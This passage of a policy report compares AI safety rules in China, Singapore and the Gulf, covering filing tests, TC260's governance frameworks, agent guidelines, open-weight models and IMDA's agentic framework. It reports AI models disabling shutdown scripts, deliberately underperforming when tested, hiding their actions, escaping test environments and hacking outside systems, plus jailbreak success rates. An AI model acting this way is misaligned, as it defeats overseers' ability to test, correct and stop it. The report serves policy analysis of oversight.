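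Training data is another possible cause. Text on the Chinese internet is already censored, so a model might absorb official views without anyone intending it. Pan and Xu tested this by also asking their questions in English, where the available text offers a much wider range of views. The Chinese models still withheld more than the American ones, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as the data.

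Data and rules are also hard to separate, because regulators have rules for the data. The 2024 TC260 document bars companies from training on information that China blocks online. A draft companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety, according to the introduction to CSET's translation. If a model knows little about a banned subject because its developer filtered the data, that is also an effect of regulation.

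A cleaner test would compare the version of a company's model prepared for filing with a version of the same model for internal use or for customers abroad. If the filed version refused far more often, the filing process would be the likely cause.

### Which requirements are substantive

The table applies the five questions from the start of the report.

| Requirement | Binding? | Measurable? | Outside check? | Penalty applied? | Severe harm? |
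|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and filing before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes, provincial and national | Yes, for skipping the assessment | Only if the tests cover it |
| Output test, 90% clean | Indirectly, through filing | Yes | Partly, as reviewers ask their own questions | None published | Slightly |
| Refusal limits, 95% and 5% | Indirectly, through filing | Yes | Partly | None published | Slightly |
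| Training-data sampling | Indirectly, through filing | Yes | Mostly company records | None published for a missed pass mark | Slightly |
| Labelling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from warnings to an order offline | No |

Filing and labelling clearly pass on the first four questions. A company that ignores them can lose its product, as the Sichuan operator did. The pass marks are precise, but how much they constrain companies depends on a review that isn't public. A company could also meet them with a question bank it wrote itself.

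All five are weak on severe harm. The 31 risks include terrorism and harm to people's health, but the tests grade a chatbot's answers to questions. They do not measure whether the model could help someone carry out an attack or whether it would stay under its developer's control.

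## Do China's rules cover the most severe risks of advanced AI?

China's official guidance now covers most of the severe risks that frontier developers worry about, including loss of control, help with making weapons, and cyberattacks that an AI carries out by itself. But the binding rules, including the filing tests, barely address these risks.

Most of the guidance is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published in a new version each September since 2024. Companies don't have to follow it, but it is a good record of how official thinking has changed.

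### From a distant scenario to reported incidents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, in a group called "ethical risks", just after changes in traditional views on work and having children. The framework devotes one sentence to the risk that future AI might gather resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans".

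TC260 was more concrete about people misusing AI. AI lowers the skill an attacker needs to find software vulnerabilities or write malicious code, and it could greatly reduce the knowledge a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. TC260 recommended guarding against weapons misuse by keeping sensitive material out of the training data and tracing who ends up using a system.

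Loss of control became more prominent in version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025. According to Reuters in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 added the risk of a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI might start to acquire resources and seek power. Preventing loss of control also became one of the framework's governing principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the government-supported Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the shift a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily.

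The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, noted a change in how TC260 treated weapons. TC260 now accepted that training a modern model inevitably brings in knowledge with both civilian and military uses, and warned that terrorists might obtain such knowledge from models that look up outside documents as they answer. Version 2.0 still recommended keeping sensitive data out of training, but that is a weaker safeguard if the model can retrieve a paper that its developer left out.

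By 2026, TC260 was describing several of these dangers as having already happened. A box in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports that some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, and still others broke out of isolation and entered outside systems. The reported breakouts closely match the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

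The 2024 text does not list models deceiving their evaluators as a risk. Such deception is awkward for a regulator because every test in the filing system relies on a model behaving the same way under test as in use. TC260 acknowledged that this deception challenges the validity of safety evaluation and people's ability to interrupt a model.

The section on cyberattacks changed in a similar way. The new version still covers criminals who give attack orders in plain language, but it adds a case in which an agent pursuing a legitimate task crosses a boundary, forms the intention to attack by itself and carries out the attack. TC260 wrote that in a severe case this could cause widespread security incidents without warning.

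The preface now covers self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI in a repeating cycle. TC260 described AI as already showing a "self-accelerating" tendency and asked whether its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control, but called only for "attention and vigilance". China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reported a more specific proposal from a speaker at a national computing conference in October 2026, that AI may improve itself but may not approve its own upgrades. The speaker also proposed stopping AI from rewriting its final goals, expanding its own resources or widening its own permissions. These proposals have no official standing.

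### How the framework grades risk

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an analysis from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, the level depends on where and how widely people use the system and how intelligent it is. Version 3.0 keeps these three criteria and calls for measures that match the risk level.

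The criteria are better suited to grading AI used in a hospital or bank than AI still in a developer's laboratory. A diagnostic system used in a thousand hospitals would score high on setting and scale even if its underlying model were unremarkable. A far more capable but unreleased model would score low on both, so its grade would depend on how much weight the assessor gave to intelligence. The filing system also leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

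A grade matters only if some duty depends on it. SESEC reported that TC260 was inviting experts to help write a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. Such a standard could eventually let inspectors use the five levels.

The longest appendix in version 3.0 is a risk-management framework for agents, at nine pages of the Chinese text. The main text lists four kinds of agent risk:

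- An agent may have too many permissions, or someone may steal its credentials.
- It may misread its instructions, or an attacker may hijack its goal.
- The tools it calls on may be compromised.
- Its memory may be false, poisoned or stolen.

These are mostly familiar security problems, and companies have commercial reasons to deal with them. A bank doesn't want its agent to pay a fraudster, even if the bank isn't worried about superintelligence.

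### What legal force it has

Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when managing the risks of AI products.

TC260 drafted version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance, with companies, research institutes and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). If a company ignored the framework, the officials reviewing its filing would probably know the text well, although no rule lets them reject a filing simply because the company had not followed it.

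Officials admit that testing has fallen behind. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards in models. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. The filing process already includes versions of self-assessment and spot checks for content, but Wang's remarks suggest that the system is far from complete for other risks.

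### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

The CAC, the state planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. As Zhao noted, China's earlier AI rules had given only limited guidance on agents. The new guidelines are "implementation opinions", a type of policy document that sets goals for officials and industry. They rank below the ministry rules on chatbots and AI companions.

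The most useful idea in China's guidelines on AI agents is to separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make by itself. The user keeps the final say over all of them. For example, an AI travel agent might compare flights freely, but ask before paying and leave a visa declaration to the traveller. The guidelines call for clear boundaries between the three kinds of decision but don't specify where they lie. Geopolitechs provides an English translation in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

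This could quite easily become a substantive requirement, because an inspector can give an agent a shopping task and see whether it asks before it pays. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) does name "behavioral loss-of-control" as a reason for the guidelines, but lists it alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. In that context, the phrase seems to mean an agent doing things its user never approved, which is a much smaller problem than an AI that nobody can stop.

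For sensitive sectors, the guidelines call for filing, testing and product recalls, with regulators deciding where companies may use agents. Lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, rely on self-assessment and industry self-regulation. Much of the rest is a list of things to "explore", "study" or "encourage". In translation, the passage on detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour is about developing better security tools. It puts no duty on any particular company, although Reuters described the guidelines as requiring developers to improve these abilities.

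Beijing also wants people to use agents. The CAC's explanation cites a national target of more than 70% adoption by 2027 for agents, smart devices and similar applications. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines promote 19 typical uses, in fields from scientific research to social governance.

Geopolitechs observes that the guidelines do not centre on catastrophic risk, and gives as a reason that many Chinese experts think loss-of-control scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, they argue, people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. These controls are sensible and would probably contain a small office agent. But four months later TC260 cited models that had disabled their shutdown scripts, and an agent that can exploit a badly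 configured system may be able to give itself more access than anyone intended.

### A benchmark and a promise of standards

In July 2026 the industry ministry started to build a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help. In its notice, the centre conceded that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs.

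The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will also cover 31 risks in five categories. The TC260 standard behind the filing tests has the same numbers, so the list is probably the same. The tests will include "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, which makes them somewhat relevant to severe misuse. But none of the six headings covers how much a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a network once its safeguards had failed.

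The third plan is the NDRC's promise of 3 November 2026 to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. It has not yet published a text or a date. Some groundwork exists, because TC260 reorganised its guidelines around the life cycle in version 2.0. Covering the early part of the cycle would add the most, since a standard for training and internal testing could apply to a powerful model months before it became a public service subject to the filing duty.

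| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it does about severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI filing | Binding | Tests answers to questions, including some on terrorism |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | Describes loss of control, deception, autonomous attack and self-improvement, and recommends measures |
| Agent guidelines, general provisions | Voluntary | Ask that users keep the final decision |
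| Agent guidelines, filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors | Planned | Would let regulators keep agents out of some uses |
| Industry ministry benchmark | Planned | Would test resistance to jailbreaks |
| Life-cycle standards | Planned | Unknown until there is a text |

### What Chinese developers do

Some Chinese companies have made promises that go beyond the rules, though they cannot be fined for breaking these promises. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments on risk management, adversarial testing before release and transparency.

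The most detailed Chinese risk framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that developers should not accept, in areas such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory then tested a range of models and reported that none had crossed a red line.

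People who talked to Chinese developers at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 came away with mixed impressions. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that the leading companies generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse received little attention.

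Part of the confusion comes from the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. Paul Triolo, who contributed to the same report, thinks its meaning is starting to widen. He described a network of laboratories, standards bodies and university institutes that now work on severe risks. The Shanghai laboratory runs OpenCompass, a large platform for testing models, and a Beijing group under the scientist Zeng Yi has built a benchmark that covers catastrophic and existential risks.

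Graylin and Triolo were probably both right about the people they met. Triolo's evidence is mostly about evaluators and Graylin's mostly about companies and regulators, and the evaluators have little power over the companies. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results affect a filing. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be testing its competitors' models.

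Several Chinese developers told Graylin that US limits on advanced chips make safety worse, because a company short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. That is plausible, but the developers would want the limits lifted even if safety were unaffected.

Foreign testers have found weak safeguards in some Chinese models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. American models have also escaped test environments, so the Kimi finding suggests that Chinese developers now face the same problem, but it is weaker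 evidence that they handle it worse.

### Why open weights are hard to regulate

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download, run and alter the model. This makes it harder to apply rules that depend on fixing problems after release, such as the 2023 duty to act promptly on forbidden content.

Suppose the developer of Lantern, the invented chatbot from the previous section, had also published the model's weights, and three weeks after release a researcher found that the model gives dangerously good help with attacks on industrial control systems. The CAC could close the chatbot that afternoon, and the company could retrain the model and publish a safer version. But neither could change or delete the copies already on computers in Jakarta or Berlin, and the people most interested in the flaw would have good reason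 to keep the old version.

Users can also remove the safeguards with some further training. TC260 recognised both problems in version 3.0, noting that others may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. It criticised closed models too, because their safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit.

If nobody can correct a model after release, a rule has to work before release. China's refusal test measures whether a model declines 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. Users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards that produce those refusals, so a better test would first try to remove them, as an attacker would, and then measure what the model can do. None of the Chinese tests described so far does this.

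Since 2024, TC260 has recommended keeping dangerous material out of the training data. This is more durable, because a model can't easily reveal information it wasn't trained on. But a user could still connect the model to a library of papers or train it on the missing material.

Stopping a release would work better, but Beijing has strong reasons not to. At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping presented openness as central to China's AI strategy, and Chinese companies increasingly earn their money from users abroad. Open models also have defensive uses. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

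Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Shanghai report, expects regulators to allow open release while they develop risk tiers, pre-release testing and post-release monitoring. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering limits on overseas access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Laboratory leaders, however, told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop releasing their weights. Graylin thought the laboratories might not know about the plans yet, officials might disagree among themselves, or the limits might be narrow. Export limits would probably serve to protect Chinese technology, but they would also give officials a way to hold back a dangerous model.

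### Is Beijing building towards binding rules?

There is a good case that the framework is an early draft of future duties. China's regulators often start with voluntary guidance and give it more force later. Labelling went from a voluntary guide to a binding rule in 25 months, and the filing tests went from a technical document to a national standard. On this view, the future duties would be based on the framework's risk grades and enforced through the filing system.

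The political signals have also become stronger. Xi said at the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control". In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. An official who proposed a test for loss of control would now have less reason to fear looking eccentric.

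The other reading is that China has warned about loss of control without requiring companies to do anything about it. The risk first appeared in the framework in September 2024. Labelling took 25 months to become a requirement, and that much time has now passed without any test, threshold or penalty for loss of control. The ministry's benchmark, designed nearly two years after the first warning, seems to reuse the old list of 31 risks. Companies notice what regulators check, and Graylin's account suggests they have concluded that they don't need to prioritise loss of control.

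Some of the language may also be meant for foreign readers. TC260 wrote the first framework to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the CAC published version 2.0 in Chinese and English, as reported in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The *Qiushi* essay is also about global governance and appeared in the same month as talks between Xi and President Trump that covered AI. China's government may sincerely worry about these risks and still find it convenient to discuss them abroad before imposing costly rules on its own companies.

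The comparison with labelling is a little unfair to regulators, because a label is much easier to check than human control, and a bad mandatory test could reward models that are good at hiding things. These reasons are much weaker for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because evaluators in several countries, including those at the Shanghai laboratory, already test for dangerous abilities in both areas.

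On present evidence, the second reading describes the rules as they stand, and the first is a reasonable forecast for some of them. Rules on agents and cyberattacks look likely to come first, because the incidents are concrete, the Cybersecurity Law already gives regulators powers, and the security establishment is worried. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. That fear could lead to strict rules for the companies that run China's power grids while leaving alone the companies that train Chinese models.

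Binding rules on self-improvement or loss of control look further off. The clearest sign of a change would be a dangerous-capability test in the next version of the filing standard, because failing it could stop a company from launching its model.

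## What do Singapore's AI frameworks ask of companies, and who checks?

Singapore's government asks companies to limit what their AI systems can do, keep named people responsible for them, test them and tell users how they work. Most of this is advice, and no regulator checks whether companies follow it. The start-up behind Lantern, the invented Chinese chatbot, could release it to the public in Singapore without a filing or a test. The start-up would still have to obey laws on personal data and online harm, and any bank that used Lantern would face firmer expectations from the financial regulator.

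### Three frameworks since 2019

IMDA published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and revised it in 2020. It covered traditional AI, such as software that scores loan applicants, and advised companies on internal oversight, human involvement in decisions and communication with customers. A second framework, published in 2024, covered generative AI. It addressed model developers as well as the companies that use their models, with advice on matters such as training data and incident reporting.

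The third framework covers AI agents. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from her ministry, MDDI. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework specifically for AI agents. IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May.

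IMDA wrote the agent framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Agents need guidance beyond the earlier advice because they can change things by themselves, for example by updating a customer database or making a payment.

### What the agent framework recommends

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks companies to decide first whether an agent suits the job, considering both the impact and the likelihood of a mistake. The impact is greater if the agent can see sensitive data, alter records or do things that are hard to reverse, so an agent that schedules meetings is less risky than one that emails people outside the company. Mistakes are more likely when the agent chooses its own steps, the task is complex, or the agent reads outside material in which an attacker could hide instructions.

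The company then sets limits on the agent. IMDA advises giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, so a coding assistant that has up-to-date documentation may not need web search. The company should be able to take the agent offline. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Some risk will remain, and the company decides whether it is tolerable, without a maximum risk level or pass mark from IMDA.

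Under the advice on human accountability, senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report faults. People should approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median.

Approval can easily become a formality because people tend to trust a system that has worked well before, a habit known as automation bias. IMDA therefore recommends short, clear approval requests, training for reviewers and audits of their decisions. Version 1.5 adds a way to measure the problem. According to Baker McKenzie, companies can track how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them.

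Technical controls cover the agent from design to daily use. Before release, companies should test whether the agent follows its procedures, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right permissions. They should repeat the tests, because an agent may handle the same task differently each time, and should test cooperating agents as a group. After release, they should widen access gradually, log what the agent does, and stop it if it tries to exceed its permissions.

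Version 1.5 also helps companies choose between kinds of control. For example, a database that rejects an agent's delete commands protects records even if the model ignores an instruction in its prompt not to delete them. The difference between these two controls matters more now that models have broken out of test environments.

The last recommendations concern the people who use agents. Customers should know from the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it is authorised to do and which person to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training, including enough practice to keep their basic skills. The May update warns that staff may otherwise be unable to run a critical process by hand when the agents fail.

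Some of these recommendations would make good rules, because an inspector could easily check whether an agent has its own identity or asks for approval before making a payment. But IMDA usually says that organisations "should consider" a measure, so a company that considered it and rejected it has arguably followed the advice.

### A ticketing agent with three levels of freedom

Version 1.5 includes more than ten case studies. One of the clearest is about Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, whose agent handles every internal request for IT help. Dayos assessed each type of request for the severity of a mistake, whether the company could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically supervise the work. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes the three tiers that resulted:

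| Tier | Type of action | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low severity and fully reversible, such as a password reset | Act alone, with a biweekly audit |
| 2 | Moderate severity and partly reversible | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, but act only with a person's approval |
| 3 | High severity and hard to reverse, such as a change to someone's permissions | Nothing |

An unrestricted agent might grant administrator rights to an intruder who poses as an employee and requests them. Under the Dayos rules, the agent cannot grant them, however convincing the request is, so a person decides.

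The case shows that a company can turn IMDA's general advice into specific limits, but it is weaker evidence that the advice caused them. The published account describes the finished design but no earlier version, and a company that sells automation has its own reasons to keep an agent away from access rights.

### AI Verify and the assurance sandbox

A company that uses the AI Verify toolkit decides for itself what to do about the results. The eleven governance principles behind Singapore's testing schemes correspond to American and international frameworks, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*.

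The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, adds an outside tester. It grew out of a pilot that matched 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation, which runs the sandbox with IMDA, limits it to applications that are in use or about to be, and excludes the foundation models underneath (*Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2025). The main risks to test for are invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and prompts designed to defeat the safeguards.

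Suppose a clinic wants to test a chatbot that summarises patients' notes. The foundation introduces it to some testing firms, and the two sides agree commercial terms. The tester might try to extract another patient's record, or count how often the chatbot invents a prescription. Within three months, the clinic and the tester write a case study for publication, which covers the tests, the tools, the difficulties and the threshold for a good result. It does not have to include the chatbot's results, so readers may not learn whether the chatbot met that threshold.

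Nobody certifies the application at the end of the exercise, and the results stay with the clinic and the tester unless one of them asks to share them with IMDA or another regulator and that regulator agrees. Regulators may watch the exercise to learn from it, but a participant can keep them out.

This secrecy is meant to encourage companies to take part, since few would volunteer a doubtful product for testing if a failure went straight to a regulator. The sandbox is also meant to build a market for testing and to supply material for future standards. But it is a weak outside check, because the company chooses the tester and may be paying it, much as companies choose and pay their financial auditors. The AI Verify Foundation has announced a plan to accredit testing firms, which could make the testers more reliable but would not require companies to use them.

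Testing also requires human judgment. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said on the AI Verify Foundation's site that running tests was easy, but knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them was hard. The pilot's organisers found that human experts were essential at every stage, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

### Which rules are law

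Most of the laws that cover AI in Singapore are not specifically about AI. MDDI named three relevant laws, on elections, online crime and fair employment, in its reply of 7 July 2026 to Alex Yeo, a member of parliament. In October 2025 it also named the laws on personal data and broadcasting. The table also includes the guidance that accompanies these laws.

| Instrument | Status | What it means for AI |
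|---|---|---|
| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Law | Prevents misuse of AI-generated or manipulated content showing candidates during elections |
| Online Criminal Harms Act | Law | Lets police disrupt scams, including those that use AI |
| Personal Data Protection Act | Law | Governs personal data that an AI system collects or uses |
| Broadcasting Act and the online safety codes under it | Law | Require large online services to protect users from harmful content |
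| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | Law | Creates a commission to tackle online harms, including AI-enabled harassment |
| Workplace Fairness Act | Law, but not yet in force in July 2026 | Requires fair hiring and employment, with or without AI tools |
| Guidelines on AI Risk Management, from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Supervisory expectations, from October 2027 | Set out how financial institutions should manage AI |
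| Health ministry's AI in Healthcare Guidelines | Sector guidance | Advise on the use of AI in healthcare |
| IMDA's model frameworks, testing starter kit and chatbot transparency guidelines | Voluntary | Advise companies in any sector |

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has gone furthest beyond voluntary advice. Its guidelines, published on 7 October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Boards and senior managers must be able to show clear responsibility for AI risks, and institutions are accountable for managing risks from AI they buy from others (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*).

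These guidelines are not law, and ignoring them is not an offence. But MAS supervises every bank in Singapore and can consider how well a bank follows them when judging how risky it is. A bank therefore has much more reason to follow them than a retailer has to follow IMDA's framework.

Singapore's government moves much more slowly when it expects companies to comply than when it gives advice. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) opened the consultation on its AI risk management guidelines on 13 November 2025. It expects institutions to meet the sections on oversight and risk management from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle by October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines will take almost three years to go from draft to full effect, while the five finished Chinese rules each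 took a year or less.

MAS is also developing Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and keep a record for auditors. If financial institutions came to rely on it, payments by agents without authority would fail, which would be a firmer control than most of what IMDA recommends.

### Participants and practice

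More than 50 organisations contributed case studies and best practices to the May update, according to Kyodo News PR Wire's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment*. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that more than 60 companies gave feedback. A consortium of 24 members, including banks and insurers, helped MAS write a toolkit on AI risk, and sandbox case studies now cover fields from recruitment to legal services.

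These numbers don't show whether companies changed their behaviour. A company can comment on a draft and then ignore the final text. The volunteers are also likely to be more careful than the average company, or more interested in publicity. A useful figure would be the share of companies in Singapore whose AI agents must get approval before making a payment, measured before and after January 2026.

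Some of the case studies do describe real changes. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, introduced AI coding assistants in phases, starting with its own employees and low-risk systems, with no connections to external tools. During that first phase, it set up central logging, tested the system against attacks and reduced the burden on the people approving the assistants' actions. However, GovTech is part of the government that wrote the advice.

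Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for permission by default before it edits files or runs commands, and a suspicious command needs approval even if the user has approved it in advance. Coding agents from other companies ask for similar approvals, so IMDA was probably recording an existing practice. IMDA describes the framework as a collection of current best practices. Spreading good habits from large companies to small ones could still be worthwhile, and The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Teo gave this as one of the framework's aims.

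The AI Verify Foundation could easily provide better evidence by publishing the combined results of sandbox tests each year, without naming any company. If the tested applications leaked data less often in 2027 than in 2026, that would at least suggest improvement.

### The argument over voluntary rules

Teo's main argument for flexible guidance is that nobody knows enough yet. In July 2026 she said that the errors and safety issues from agents "are honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). IMDA improved its advice on third-party agents and automation bias within four months, whereas a detailed law passed in January might have fixed version 1.0 in place. MDDI gave Yeo another reason, which is that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give agencies useful feedback for later policy.

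This is a good argument for keeping the details out of a statute, but not for leaving companies without a legal duty. Parliament could require a person's approval before an agent takes an irreversible action above a certain value, and leave IMDA to revise the technical details every few months. China's filing system works roughly this way, with a binding rule backed by a standard that TC260 can update.

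Companies don't have to comply with the frameworks, and members of parliament have repeatedly pressed MDDI on this. In February Cai Yinzhou asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the framework. MDDI replied that testing standards were still developing and pointed to its guidelines and AI Verify, but did not describe any audit. In May Sylvia Lim, an opposition member, asked what would turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI said it would keep monitoring how sectors used agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not say what would lead it to make the standards enforceable.

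In November the government was still cautious. Another member, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a national registry where anyone could verify an agent's identity and authority. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but said the government would assess whether such a registry "may eventually be needed".

Ministers' best reply to the objection is that companies remain liable under existing law. If an AI agent leaks customer records, the regulator can act against the company under the data protection law, whether or not the company read IMDA's advice. A court might also treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company does, which would give it some legal weight without a new statute.

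This reply works well for familiar harms that someone notices, but less well in three other situations. A job applicant may never find out that an agent rejected the application unfairly. Some of IMDA's advice, such as telling customers they are dealing with an agent, has no general legal duty behind it, as Lim pointed out in her question. And liability comes after the harm, so it offers little protection against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

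### What applies to frontier developers

Very little in these documents applies specifically to frontier developers, and none of it is binding. The 2024 framework gives model developers advice, the agent framework treats them as one part of a supply chain, and the sandbox does not test their models. A developer serving users in Singapore must obey the same general laws as any other company, but none of the laws in the table requires it to test a model for dangerous abilities or to hold back one that fails.

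Customers may put pressure on these developers. MAS will expect a bank to manage the risks of a model it buys, so the bank has a reason to ask for test results. IMDA advises companies to settle security and performance terms in their contracts, and to restrict an agent's access if the supplier's product lacks good controls. But a bank mostly worries about errors, leaks and fraud, and may never ask about biological weapons or loss of control.

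The government takes severe cyber risks seriously. In May 2026, MDDI told parliament that attacks run from start to finish by autonomous agents were "a matter of time". In July, MAS and the banks' association set up a taskforce on cyber risks from frontier models. According to CNA, nobody had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent on a Singapore government agency as of early October. These measures help potential victims prepare but don't change developers' obligations.

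Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute, and AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reported that Teo wants the country to become better at evaluating advanced models. She takes civil aviation as her example for AI safety, but aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, and the institute's work gives Singapore no comparable power over an AI model. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which helps to explain why Singapore has also worked internationally, through the research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus and the plan reported in CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

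## What do the Gulf states require of AI developers?

No Gulf state had a general AI statute in force in early December 2026. A company that builds or sells AI models there must obey data-protection law and faces extra requirements if its customers are banks. Most documents specifically about AI are guidance. The main exception is a law the United Arab Emirates (UAE) issued on 8 December 2026, which applies to government departments.

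Saudi Arabia's AI documents are ethics principles, guidelines and a risk framework. Its best-known AI bill, a 2025 draft, is about data centres that would operate under foreign law and has little to do with model safety. The "AI Basic Act" that some websites attribute to Saudi Arabia is a South Korean law.

### What the national strategies say

In a 2025 study, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, who all work at institutions in the Gulf, compared one AI strategy from each of the six Gulf states. The strategies were published between 2018 and 2024, and the researchers excluded ten other documents as not relevant enough. They read the six alongside privacy laws, official statements and press reports. Two researchers sorted the texts into fixed categories and agreed well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

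All six strategies mention privacy, and five mention accountability. Only three mention human oversight (the UAE, Bahrain and Oman), and three mention robustness and safety (the UAE, Kuwait and Oman). The Saudi strategy mentions neither, though the Saudi authorities have since written about both.

The study also gives each principle a score based on ln(6/n), where n is the number of strategies that mention it. Privacy scores zero because all six strategies mention it, while human oversight, which three mention, starts from ln(6/3), or 0.69. The score measures how unusual a principle is in the region, not how seriously a government takes it.

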